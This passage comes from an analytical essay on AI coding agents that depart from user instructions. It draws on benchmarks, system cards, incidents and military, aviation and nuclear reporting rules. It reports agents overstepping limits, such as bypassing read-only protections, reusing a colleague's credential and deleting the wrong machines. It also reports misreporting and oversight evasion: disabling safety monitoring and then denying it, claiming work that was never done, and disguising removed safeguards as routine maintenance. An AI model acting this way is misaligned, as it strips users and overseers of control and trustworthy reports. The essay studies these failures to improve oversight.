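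People who want agents to have more freedom can answer several of these points. They can argue that users are less often available to reply quickly. An agent may work for hours while its user sleeps or supervises other agents, and if it stops at the first problem, the rest of that time is wasted. OpenAI concedes part of this when it says that confirming every step is impractical.

But a user usually chooses when to leave, whereas an enemy cuts a captain's radio without warning. The user can therefore take two minutes before leaving to tell the agent what to do if the script fails. The agent can also set the last table aside and get on with the rest of the job while it waits for an answer. That leaves fewer cases in which waiting would defeat the user's purpose.

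They can also point out that literal compliance sometimes does harm. The tampered wiki page and the *Camperdown* show that obedience is not a safe default. In most such cases, though, the agent can prevent the harm by stopping and asking. The argument therefore supports a broad right to refuse, but it supports substituting a different method only in the smaller group of cases where both continuing and stopping would do serious damage.

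The most persuasive reply is that latitude can vary by task and change over time. Armies already give a well-trained unit more freedom than a new one, and a user can give an agent more freedom on a particular kind of fix once it has a good record with it.

An agent needs a longer track record when its mistakes could do more harm. In the database example, the agent must fail less than one time in ten. If users have reviewed 30 of its fixes and accepted all of them, they can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 10%. An agent that failed at least that often would have less than a 5% chance of getting 30 fixes in a row right (0.9³⁰ is about 0.04). If a mistake could waste 9,990 hours, the failure rate must be below one in a thousand, and users would need to see about 3,000 cases without a failure to be equally confident. Both figures assume that the cases are alike and independent,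 and that users would have noticed a bad fix.

A single team will rarely see 3,000 similar fixes. A developer could collect them much faster across its customers, an advantage no army has. The pooled record would be good evidence that the commands work, but weaker evidence that a particular team can do without the script's log, because other teams may not have needed one.

A cautious team could first let the agent correct misspelt column names in a copy of the script without asking. After 30 or so accepted corrections, it might allow handwritten commands on a test database. If those went well, it could allow them on small live tables with a fresh backup. It might never let the agent delete data on its own judgement. The team would also have good reason to go back a step whenever the provider replaced the model, since the record would cover only the old model's work.

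## How often do AI agents go beyond or around their instructions?

Published rates range from fewer than 1 in 10,000 to 94 in 100. The low figure comes from Anthropic's monitoring of a model's ordinary output. The high one comes from a test by Lim and Neo in which a read-only file kept the agent from finishing its task. Both figures can be right because they count different things under different conditions.

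Most tests count extra actions, such as deleting a file the user never mentioned, so they measure how often agents go beyond the task. Fewer tests specify a method and check whether the agent follows it. These are the closest match to an agent that abandons the migration script and writes its own commands.

### Extra actions during ordinary tasks

Qu and colleagues built 500 test tasks around their definition of an overeager action. Each task combines a harmless request with a few files and at least one trap, an out-of-scope action that the test can detect. In the tidying case, deleting the only copy of the passwords is a trap. The researchers kept a task only if an agent could finish it without triggering a trap, and if a reckless scripted agent triggered more traps than a cautious one. They scored the logs with fixed rules rather than an AI judge. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that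 the rules had missed nothing, but about a quarter of the actions they flagged were false positives, all from one type of trap.

The researchers ran the tasks about 7,500 times on four coding products: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. A product here is the software that gives a model its tools and decides when to stop and ask the user. The same product can run models from different companies.

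The average overeager rate across the combinations of product and model was 10.8%, but the products differed widely. Three that normally carry on without asking had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%. Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, triggered a trap in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands. Asking first did not seem to reduce task completion much, since OpenHands finished about 75% of its tasks and the others finished between 70% and 74%. That comparison slightly favors OpenHands because it excludes the runs in which OpenHands ran out of time.

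In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one included a passage stating what the user consented to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 triggered no traps with the passage, but without it triggered a trap in 13 of the 76 tasks (17.1%). When Claude Code ran Sonnet 4.6 instead, removing the passage raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%.

The 17-point jump is probably close to the largest effect such a passage can have, because the researchers chose those tasks by hand. When they also varied the wording, the files and the distractions across the full set, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points. Qu and colleagues treat the result mainly as a warning to test designers, since a test that spells out the limits no longer measures whether an agent can infer them. Users can draw a more encouraging lesson, that a sentence about scope takes almost no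 effort to add and sometimes helps a lot.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to provoke as many failures as possible. It ran the same four products with five models, 500 times per combination, for 10,000 runs in all. It steered some of each combination's runs towards the kinds of task where that combination had already overstepped, and added a little pressure to the prompts or files. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of runs overall, and the rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The paper says that these are rates a determined tester can elicit, and that ordinary users would see lower ones.

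In one of its tasks, which is close to the database example, the user asks the agent to move an old database to a new structure and reuse the existing configuration. A file in the same folder holds live production credentials. All four products completed the migration file and wrote the live credentials into it, where anyone who can open the file can read them. A test that checked only the new structure would have passed all four.

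OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study and by far the highest average, 36%, in the second. The change in the counting rule may explain much of this. SNARE also counts a run as overeager if the agent adds or removes any file the task didn't call for, even one the user would have accepted, so a product that leaves working files behind would do badly. The two studies also used different versions of some models. It would be unwise to choose a product based on either ranking.

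### Continuing real sessions

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. To make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests, Lim and Neo started from 100 real coding sessions in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection. They cut each session partway through, then had another AI model play the user and write the computer's responses from that point on. They ran three models through three situations per session, for a total of 900 runs.

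The continuations seem to have passed as real sessions. When a judge model compared them with other real sessions, it picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios invented from scratch. In five of the 900 runs the agent raised the possibility that something was artificial, but it never concluded that it was in a test.

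The situation mattered far more than the model:

| Situation | Runs out of 100 in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| A colleague's valid credential is within reach | 1 to 6 |
| The user only asks questions, and the agent changes files | 6 to 31 |
| The file that the task requires is read-only | 87 to 94 |

The credential figures are probably too low, because in some runs the agent never came across the credential.

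In the third situation, the user wanted a feature that required changing one particular file, but the file was read-only. All three models nearly always got around the protection instead of stopping to tell the user. In one run, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, tried six different ways. Some of this is forgivable, because files can become read-only by accident and a user might be glad to have the problem fixed. But in another run, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, correctly identified the protection as deliberate and removed it anyway.

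To test whether the models had misunderstood, Lim and Neo repeated the 100 runs with a written project rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer got around the protection in any run. Kimi K3 still did in 13 runs. In one of them, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then reasoned, "I need to work around it."

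A model with no failures in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and Kimi K3's 13 failures in 100 could reflect a true rate from about 8% to 21%. Even so, the drop from around 90 failures to zero is too large to be luck. Without the rule, the models treated the obstacle as a fault to repair, much as a coding agent might treat a script that stops on purpose when it finds unpaid invoices.

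Most of the behaviour was mild. On a scale from 1 to 10, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven runs in ten got the lowest score. With the written rule in place, the average score in read-only runs fell for the two models that obeyed it and rose slightly for Kimi K3.

The scoring has weak points. DeepSeek V4 Flash both played the user and judged the results, and it is from the same family as one of the models tested. A person rechecked 30 runs and agreed with the judge on every credentials or read-only-file case they could decide, but on only seven of ten cases about questions. After weighting, only 55% of the judge's positive verdicts on questions were confirmed. In the disputed runs, the agent had edited a comment or a document while answering, which counted under the judge's instructions but seemed immaterial to the person. If the same proportion applied to Kimi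 K3, its 31 would fall to about 17.

### Agents told to follow a set procedure

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tests most directly whether agents replace a stated method with another. An agent has 50 files to check and is supposed to open them one at a time, as an auditor might require, but it also has a tool that reads them all at once. The logs record which tool it used, regardless of what it told the user. Shin compared a plain request with one that explicitly forbade batch reading.

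| Model | Compliance, plain request | Compliance, batch reading forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% |

The poor results in the first column are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the agents were told which method to use. Shin gives the wording of the plain request as "check these files". If the agent received no other instruction, it was choosing a method, not departing from one. The effect of a deadline also suggests this. Claude Sonnet 4's compliance rose from 0% to 100% when the request added that the work was due the next day, and it would be odd for a deadline to make an agent take the slower route. However, Shin also reports that the same model agreed to the procedure in all ten plain sessions, so there must have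 been a procedure to agree to.

The second column, which is easier to interpret, shows that four of the six models complied nearly every time once the request ruled out the shortcut, while GPT-4o never did. Shin also found that a single correcting message brought the agent back to the procedure in all 30 sessions where he tried it. The models are old and one person ran the study, so it is worth repeating with current agents.

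Compliance also varied with the kind of procedure. The six models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when instructed to, but when instructed to find and mask personal information before analysing a set of records, they did so only 4% of the time. Otherwise they went straight to the analysis, even though they had no batch tool that offered a shortcut. A database agent might skip a backup in the same way, since the table looks the same afterwards whether or not it made one.

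Other tests give agents a longer task with rules, and score the outcome separately from whether they followed the rules. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents handle cases on behalf of patients. They reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those. Most often, they acted without a permission they needed. They also acted before they had the evidence to justify it, or did something the rules prohibited. Across all the runs, 82% of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent.

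Agents broke rules more often as the cases got harder. Among runs that reached the outcome, the share with a violation rose from 11% on easy cases to 24% on standard ones and 45% on hard ones. A buyer who chose the model that completed the most cases would not have chosen the one that followed procedure best.

Counts like these can also make violations seem more serious than they are. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on *τ²-bench*, the successor to the airline test, and found a procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). By far the most frequent violation across the model's runs was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade but no customer would notice. A single percentage lumps this together with more serious violations, such as skipping a required confirmation.

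Testers now seem to give more weight to whether agents follow the prescribed method. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models five times each on 285 tasks with written procedures, and none reached very high compliance. *CXBench* (2026) grades customer-service agents on process separately from outcome. *One Step at a Time* (2026) counts a correct answer only if the agent carried out at least half of the prescribed procedure. That threshold is lenient, since an agent could skip steps such as making a backup or keeping a log and still pass.

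### What developers complain about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing ordinary work rather than controlled tests designed to tempt them. They collected 20,574 coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, some of them from SWE-chat, and counted a problem only when the developer objected or corrected the agent. An AI model searched the sessions for such episodes, and a second pass removed nearly half of its finds for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

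The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% of episodes, making this the most common problem. It misread what the developer wanted in 27% and went beyond the request on its own initiative in 10%. An episode could have more than one label. These are percentages of complaints, and multiplying them by the number of complaints per session gives about 30 broken constraints and eight cases of overreach per 100 sessions. Because one session can contain several broken constraints, fewer than 30 sessions in 100 will have had one.

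In this record, agents went against something the developer had said nearly four times as often as they did something extra. This suggests that tests of extra actions measure the less common failure, although the two kinds may not be equally harmful. Some of the broken constraints concerned method in the strict sense. For example, one developer wanted a minimal change to let a single database column hold empty values, but the agent built a full migration workflow. In other cases the agent was too cautious, such as when it asked for confirmation again after the developer had told it to stop.

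Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the broken constraints to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They attribute only 5% to the agent following its default habits, such as its idea of good practice, over the developer's request. Agents may therefore only rarely overrule users because they think they know better. But the cause is hard to determine from a log, and "failed to follow the instruction" is partly a label for cases with no better explanation. The AI model's cause labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

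In nine out of ten episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation or deleting uncommitted work. Developers probably did much to keep that number low. In 91% of the cases where the conversation shows a resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back.

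Agents that developers run from a command line, often on larger delegated jobs, broke constraints in 49% of their episodes, compared with 32% for agents built into a code editor. Command-line agents also did a larger share of their damage outside the code, to shared projects and external services. Developers used different agents for different work in the two settings, so the setting may not be the cause.

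Problems became less frequent per developer message over the period. Broken constraints made up a growing share of them, while the shares of overreach and faulty code fell.

Any study of complaints misses changes that developers quietly undo and deviations they never discover, such as a skipped review. The sessions also come from people who chose to publish them, which probably excludes most company databases.

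### What the AI companies report

Model developers can observe far more traffic than outside researchers can, at least within their own companies. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI took the opening parts of real internal coding sessions, had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, each continue them, and graded the results with a monitoring system. The new model more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

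Two of the incidents it published bear on the difference between helping a user and substituting the model's own choices for theirs. In one, a user authorised the deletion of three remote machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it cleared three others, ending work that was running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. The model kept close to the stated method but applied it to different machines. In the other, a user asked the model to keep a job running. When the job lost access to its files, the model found stored credentials and moved them to another machine, which the user had never authorised.

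Other companies describe a similar pattern. Lim and Neo quote Moonshot's account of "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, which sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request. They also quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports rare attempts to get around restrictions "to achieve some version of a user-specified goal". The phrase "some version" matters because the user may not want a version other than the one they asked for.

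Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 had lapses, including working with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found that these lapses served the user's task, not some aim of the model's own. This rate isn't directly comparable to SNARE's 19.5%, because a completion is a single response and a long task takes many. If a task needed 100 completions and each had a one in 10,000 chance of a lapse, about one task in 100 would include one. Ordinary work also contains far fewer temptations than a test designed around them.

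Training can evidently reduce the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also tested whether models would go outside the authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

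The halving is a better guide to everyday use than the result on the harder test. OpenAI designed that test after a particular security incident, and a model can improve more on a known kind of trap than on the messy requests of ordinary work. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what such results can show.

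### Losses outside the laboratory

In July 2025, Replit's agent destroyed company records during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the running system, so it also broke a constraint. In the PocketOS data loss of 2026, an agent running on a Claude model inside Cursor carried out a destructive command without a person having to confirm it. The backup was lost too because it was stored alongside the database. The person who reported the loss said it took nine seconds.

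Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

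Like the famous military cases, these incidents can't show how often failures happen. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so a developer that looks hard for failures and reports them will appear worse than one that does neither.

### Why agents overstep

One explanation is that training rewards agents for finishing tasks. A developer can automatically check whether code passes its tests, but it is harder to check whether the agent respected a request to keep the change small. Tang and colleagues think this may be why broken constraints make up a growing share of complaints and faulty code a shrinking share. Moonshot suspects that training Kimi K3 on long tasks made it too proactive. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause, and has seen stronger effects when the model's standing instructions emphasise persistence.

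The results from BABA-Bench fit this account, because an agent that has learned to value completing tasks should cut more corners when the proper route is difficult. But harder cases may also just contain more rules to break, which could explain the same results.

Shin goes further and offers a proof that the problem is inevitable when training rewards only what a model writes. Shin argues that two models can earn the same reward even though one follows procedures better, because the reward doesn't depend on what they do. This shows that such training doesn't favor the better model, but not that it will produce the worse one. Developers also reward agents for results, such as code that runs, and the proof doesn't cover those rewards.

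None of these studies ran the cleanest test, which would be to train the same model twice with different rewards and compare how often each version oversteps. OpenAI made several changes before Astra's flags halved, including changes to the data used early in training and to how it graded the model's later practice. The improvement therefore supports the general idea but doesn't show which change caused it.

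Unclear instructions account for another part. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to assume an action was allowed unless someone had explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. In Qu and colleagues' notation, such an agent includes in A, the set of authorised actions, everything the user forgot to exclude. Its behaviour should improve sharply once someone states the limit, which is roughly what happened when the consent passage was present, when Lim and Neo added the rule about read-only files, and when Shin forbade batch reading.

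Yet agents sometimes disobey even clear instructions. GPT-4o ignored Shin's prohibition every time, and Kimi K3 read the rule about protected files and still broke it in 13 runs. Tang and colleagues trace only 15% of their episodes to a vague or incomplete request. That figure may be too low, because developers are more likely to object when an agent ignores a clear order than when they realise their own request was muddled.

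The design of the product also matters, perhaps more than the choice of model. In the SNARE runs, the product accounted for 56% of the explained variation between combinations, the model for 21%, and interactions between the two for the rest. GLM-5 overstepped in 8% of runs inside Claude Code and 57% inside OpenHands. But OpenHands came out best under one counting rule and worst under another, so the runs are stronger evidence that design matters than of which design is good.

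Product designers also face pressure to keep agents from being too cautious. OpenAI tests its models for needless requests for confirmation, which it treats as a way of avoiding the task. To let GPT-5.6 work more independently, it trained the model to avoid overwriting a user's work instead of continuing to rely on extra-cautious prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than its predecessor at avoiding overwrites but matched it at finishing the task without one.

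Shin's experiment gives the strongest evidence that tool design affects compliance. When he removed the batch tool, average compliance rose from 0% to 75% with no retraining. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 reached only 24%. A team could do something similar by letting its agent write to the live database only through the migration script. The agent could still find the error and propose a fix, but it could not change the last table by hand, even when the user would have welcomed the change.

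## What must the agent report after it deviates?

If a user tells an agent to use a migration script and the agent changes the last table by hand, it should tell the user, even if it had good reasons. Otherwise the user will believe that the script converted every table, and may repeat this to a colleague or run the same script on another database. Armies have long required anyone who deviates to report it, and the regulators of American aircraft and nuclear plants do the same.

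### The duty in military doctrine

The German manuals of 1906 and 1933 required an officer who changed his orders to report the change. The 1921 manual's passage on changing a mission, as Sonnenberger quotes it, makes the officer responsible for the change but doesn't mention reporting it.

Sonnenberger plausibly links the 1933 clause to the spread of radio. During the First World War, Colonel Fritz von Lossberg found that in battle a message took eight to ten hours to travel between the front line and a division's headquarters. A superior could do little with news that old. Radio made reports fast enough to act on, so it made more sense to insist on them. German doctrine now requires a report as soon as possible.

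The U.S. Army likewise expects a subordinate who adjusts the plan to report the new situation when able. But it divides responsibility differently. Subordinates are accountable to their commander for how they use delegated authority. The commander alone answers for what subordinates do with that authority, and so has an obvious interest in hearing about their decisions. The Army's manual also quotes the British general J.F.C. Fuller, who warned that a headquarters out of touch with the front ends up fighting a "mythical" battle of its own.

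The evening before the battle of Königgrätz in 1866 shows how useful a prompt report can be. Patrols from the Prussian First Army found what they took to be a large part of the Austrian army. The First Army's commander decided to move his divisions into attack positions early the next morning. At half past nine that evening he sent a messenger to ask the Second Army for support, and soon afterwards an aide woke the king and Moltke with the news.

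Moltke concluded that the whole Austrian army was there and that the First Army would fail if it attacked alone. Under the new plan, the First Army would hold the Austrians in front while the Second Army struck their right flank. Another aide delivered the plan at four in the morning, and the Prussians won the battle that day. The First Army's commander was acting on his own initiative rather than refusing an order, but his report let his superiors correct his estimate of the enemy and bring in an army he did not command.

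A report can also show the user that their instruction was wrong. If the agent says only that the migration succeeded, the user will run the faulty script again.

### Pilots and controllers

American pilots may break the general flying rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency demands. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to send a written report to the Federal Aviation Administration only if the agency asks for one. AOPA, a pilots' association, notes that the report has no set form and may be handwritten.

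A user's instruction is more like an air traffic controller's clearance, which is subject to a stricter rule. *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a pilot depart from a clearance only with an amended clearance, in an emergency, or when the aircraft's collision-avoidance system calls for a manoeuvre. In the last two cases, the pilot must notify the controller as soon as possible, without waiting to be asked.

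The written report can wait because an FAA official can do little for an aircraft in trouble. The controller needs to know about the deviation sooner because they are directing other aircraft around the path the pilot was supposed to follow, and may send one of them into the new path.

According to the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*, a pilot who has to deviate in an emergency should also obtain an amended clearance. The emergency doesn't let the pilot choose the route for the rest of the flight. Similarly, an agent that has changed one table by hand should get new instructions before it changes another that way.

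Pilots may have to report even when they have broken no rule. If a controller gives an aircraft priority in an emergency, the air traffic facility can ask the pilot for a detailed report within 48 hours. An agent should likewise tell the user if it affects other people while following its instructions exactly, for instance if the script locks a table that the shop needs.

### Nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's licence sets conditions on how its staff may run it. The Code of Federal Regulations allows them to depart from those conditions in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect public health and safety and no adequate action that the licence allows is immediately apparent. At a working plant, a licensed senior operator or someone with higher authority must approve the departure beforehand.

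The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explains that the decision to depart passes to a more senior manager if one is available. The manager needn't hold an operator's licence or get the senior operator's agreement, though a plant may choose to require both people to agree. So the rule ensures that someone with enough authority makes the decision, but it doesn't guarantee a second opinion. A user who is about to board a night flight could similarly name a colleague who can approve a change to the database.

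The plant must then notify the commission as soon as practical, and within an hour at most. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows more time for some events that sound worse. For example, a plant that has not declared an emergency has eight hours to report that one of its main safety barriers is seriously degraded. The shorter limit for a deliberate departure makes sense because the commission can no longer assume that the plant is running under approved conditions.

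After the first call, the plant must immediately report further information as the event continues, including the results of its assessments, how well its protective measures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The last requirement is unusual, and it is useful because people who have just improvised a solution tend to describe what they know, but the reader may recognise the part that puzzled them.

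These deadlines may change, since in 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed revising many of its rules. But Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a separate set of rules for commercial plants, also has the one-hour limit.

### The agent's duty to inform

Aviation and nuclear regulators write their rules for emergencies, but the law of agency has a broader duty that applies whether or not the agent has deviated. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal about facts the agent knows or should know, without waiting to be asked, if it has reason to know that the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties.

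The duty has two limits that suit a coding agent. The principal can say what they want to hear, so a user may tell the agent not to report every corrected typo. The agent also need not disclose facts when that would violate a superior duty to someone else. For example, a report on a damaged customer table can give the number of records affected without copying customers' addresses into a chat that the whole team can read.

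An incomplete report gives the agent little defence. Under Section 4.06, a principal who approves an unauthorised act afterwards is not bound by that approval if they unknowingly lacked material facts. If the agent doesn't mention that a log entry is missing and the user replies "great, thanks", the user has not really accepted a change without a log.

### What to put in the report

An agent can model much of its report on what regulators require. Companies that carry loads outside a helicopter must tell the FAA within ten days if they break the rules in an emergency. Under *Emergency operations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA can then require a complete report of the deviation and the reasons for it. The nuclear rules also require results and any unexplained behaviour. Pilots who deviate ask for an amended clearance, and the agent should likewise ask the user for a decision.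 A coding agent should also list its assumptions, because the user often knows why they chose the method, while the agent is guessing.

| What the report should contain | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | Check that the agent understood it |
| What the agent did instead | Judge whether they would have allowed it |
| Why it did so | Fix the instruction or the tool that failed |
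| What it assumed or could not explain | Catch a mistake that the agent had no way to notice |
| What else the change affected | Warn colleagues and customers |
| How to undo it, and what that would cost | Reverse it while this is still cheap |
| What the user must decide, and by when | Act without having to reconstruct the whole job |

Suppose the user is on a night flight, the billing department needs the last table at eight, and the user has allowed the agent to write to the database. After changing the table, the agent could send this:

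> I converted the *orders* table with my own commands instead of the migration script you asked me to use for all twelve tables. The script converted the other eleven, but it stopped on *orders* at 02:10 when it reached its ten-minute limit, and reversed its partial changes. I messaged you at 02:15 but got no reply. Billing needs the table at 08:00, so at 02:40 I copied it and ran the conversion in small batches. The record counts match, and my commands are saved next to the script. I assumed the time limit was a default setting, not a safeguard, and I don't know why only this table was slow. The script's log doesn't include my change, so anyone who runs the script again may convert *orders* twice. Checkout was slow for about six minutes. I haven't told anyone else. You can undo my change by restoring the copy, but that would erase the orders placed since 02:40 (37 so far). Could you tell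 me before 08:00 whether to keep the new table and, if so, whether to add it to the log? I won't change anything else until you reply.

The user may know that a colleague added the time limit after the shop froze during a sale. In that case the third paragraph is the most important one, but an agent that was sure of its assumption might have left it out.

The agent could instead have written, "All twelve tables are on the new structure. I resolved a timeout on *orders* by processing it in batches." Both sentences are true, but most readers would conclude that the script had done the work, so the agent should report the deviation in the first sentence.

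The report also has to reach the people the deviation affects. A colleague who runs the script next week may never see the user's chat, so the agent should ask to leave a note where that colleague will look.

### Do agents disclose what they did?

Agents sometimes don't report their deviations. Lim and Neo found that after GPT-5.6 Terra removed a file's deliberate protection in one run, it continued for another sixty messages without raising the matter with the user or restoring the protection. It had described each step as it worked, but as routine maintenance. For example, when the edit first failed, the model wrote that it would "restore owner write permission". Someone reading along might not have realised that it was removing a safeguard.

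In another of Lim and Neo's runs, the agent didn't hand a decision back to the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro used a colleague's account to submit the user's code for review. The simulated user objected that this would notify the colleague's team and credit the colleague with the work, then asked whether the model could close the submission or the user should do it later. The model worked out that closing it would require the colleague's account again. It used the account a second time instead of explaining this and letting the user choose.

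Agents can also be open about overstepping. When a user asked how feasible a change would be, the same model made the change and replied that the change was fully feasible because it had already implemented it. The user could reverse the edit at once, but an honest report doesn't authorise an act after the fact, and the user still had to deal with a change they had only asked about.

A false report is worse than no report because the user may stop looking. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. After Replit's agent destroyed company records in 2025, its user, Jason Lemkin, said the agent told him he could not roll the database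 back. He tried anyway and recovered the records, which he would have lost permanently if he had believed the agent.

Models have also reported work they never did. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. When users challenged it, it made up elaborate excuses. The model is old now, and it was answering questions in a chat rather than working as a coding agent. But a database agent that claimed to have tested a backup it never opened would be making the same kind of false report.

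An agent's promise to use the script is also weak evidence that it did, since Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in Shin's plain sessions and then ignored it.

None of this shows how often agents disclose their deviations. Lim and Neo counted how often models got around the protection, but not how often the models admitted it. A proper study would look only at runs in which the agent deviated and compare each final report with a record of the agent's actions. If an agent deviates in one run out of 100 and hides it, its summaries are accurate 99% of the time even though it has disclosed none of its deviations.

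### Reports that nobody reads

A fair objection to requiring reports is that users already get more messages than they read. Suppose an agent sends 40 reports a day, only one of them matters, and the user reads eight at random. The user has a 20% chance of seeing the important one. If the agent instead sends three and logs the rest, the user will probably read all three. Even if the agent picks out the important report only 80% of the time, the user is then four times as likely to see it.

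The nuclear regulations are also selective about what plants must report. For some safety systems, a plant needn't report that a single component failed if backup equipment in the same system was ready to do the job.

An agent that decides what counts as important can bury its own mistakes, perhaps without meaning to. Users can reduce that risk by naming a few changes that always need a separate report. For a live database, these might include any deletion, any use of another person's credential and any skipped backup. If the list also included changes to permissions, the agent would have to report removing a file protection, whether or not it thought the protection mattered.

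### Reports that come too late

A report limits harm only if it arrives while some of the harm can still be prevented. Suppose an error in the handwritten commands garbles 20 new orders an hour. The team will have at most 20 orders to repair if the agent reports the change within an hour, but 160 if it waits eight hours for the user to wake up and ask.

Prompt reporting helps much less when the damage is irreversible. If an agent deletes the only copy of a system's passwords and tells the user at once, the user can start issuing new ones, but nobody can recover the old ones. A promise to report afterwards therefore doesn't justify letting an agent take such a step without asking. The nuclear rules reflect this, since they require someone to approve the departure beforehand and also set the one-hour deadline for reporting it.

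### When the reporter is at fault

The agent that writes the report may have caused the problem, and may have misunderstood it. An agent that mistakes a safeguard for a broken setting will honestly report that it repaired a setting, so the user also needs information that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

Within an hour of declaring an alert or a more serious emergency, a nuclear plant must activate a system that transmits plant data to regulators, in addition to making its own report. A software team can similarly supplement an agent's report by having the database and the operating system record every change. The agent must not be able to edit or switch off that record, since the agents in OpenAI's two cases had weakened the monitoring itself.

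A program can then compare the independent record with the agent's report. Changes that appear only in the record are ones the agent left out, while changes that appear only in the report are ones it claims to have made but apparently didn't. If the agent reported 60 of the 61 recorded changes, the user can look into the one missing change instead of reading a long log.

This comparison would not catch a report like GPT-5.6 Terra's if the model listed the change as a permission repair. The change would appear in both sets, and only someone who knew what the protection was for could see that the description was misleading. Users can check a report against records of what the agent did, but those records rarely show why it did it, so users still need the report to understand the decision.

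Punishing officers who report their deviations honestly can lead others to keep quiet about theirs. In December 1941, Guderian told his superiors that he would file Hitler's order against retreat and not pass it on to his units. He lost his command within days. A few weeks earlier, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt had reported that he could not carry out an order to hold his ground, and asked Hitler to change the order or dismiss him. Hitler dismissed him, then had to accept the retreat anyway. François, by contrast, suffered no consequences for attacking in 1914 without telling his headquarters.

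The same incentive can arise when a developer trains an agent or a user decides how much to trust it. Let *r* be the penalty for a reported deviation, *h* the penalty for a hidden one, and *d* the chance that someone discovers a hidden one. The agent does better by reporting only if *r* is less than *d* × *h*. If *r* is 1 and people discover one hidden deviation in ten, *h* must be more than 10. If an independent record raises *d* to 0.9, *h* only has to be more than about 1.1.

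The U.S. Army tries to keep *r* low by telling commanders to support subordinates who make good-faith mistakes during training. But *r* should not fall to zero, or an agent could do whatever it liked as long as it reported it afterward. A user who receives the same report three times should either change the instruction to allow that deviation or remove the access that makes it possible.
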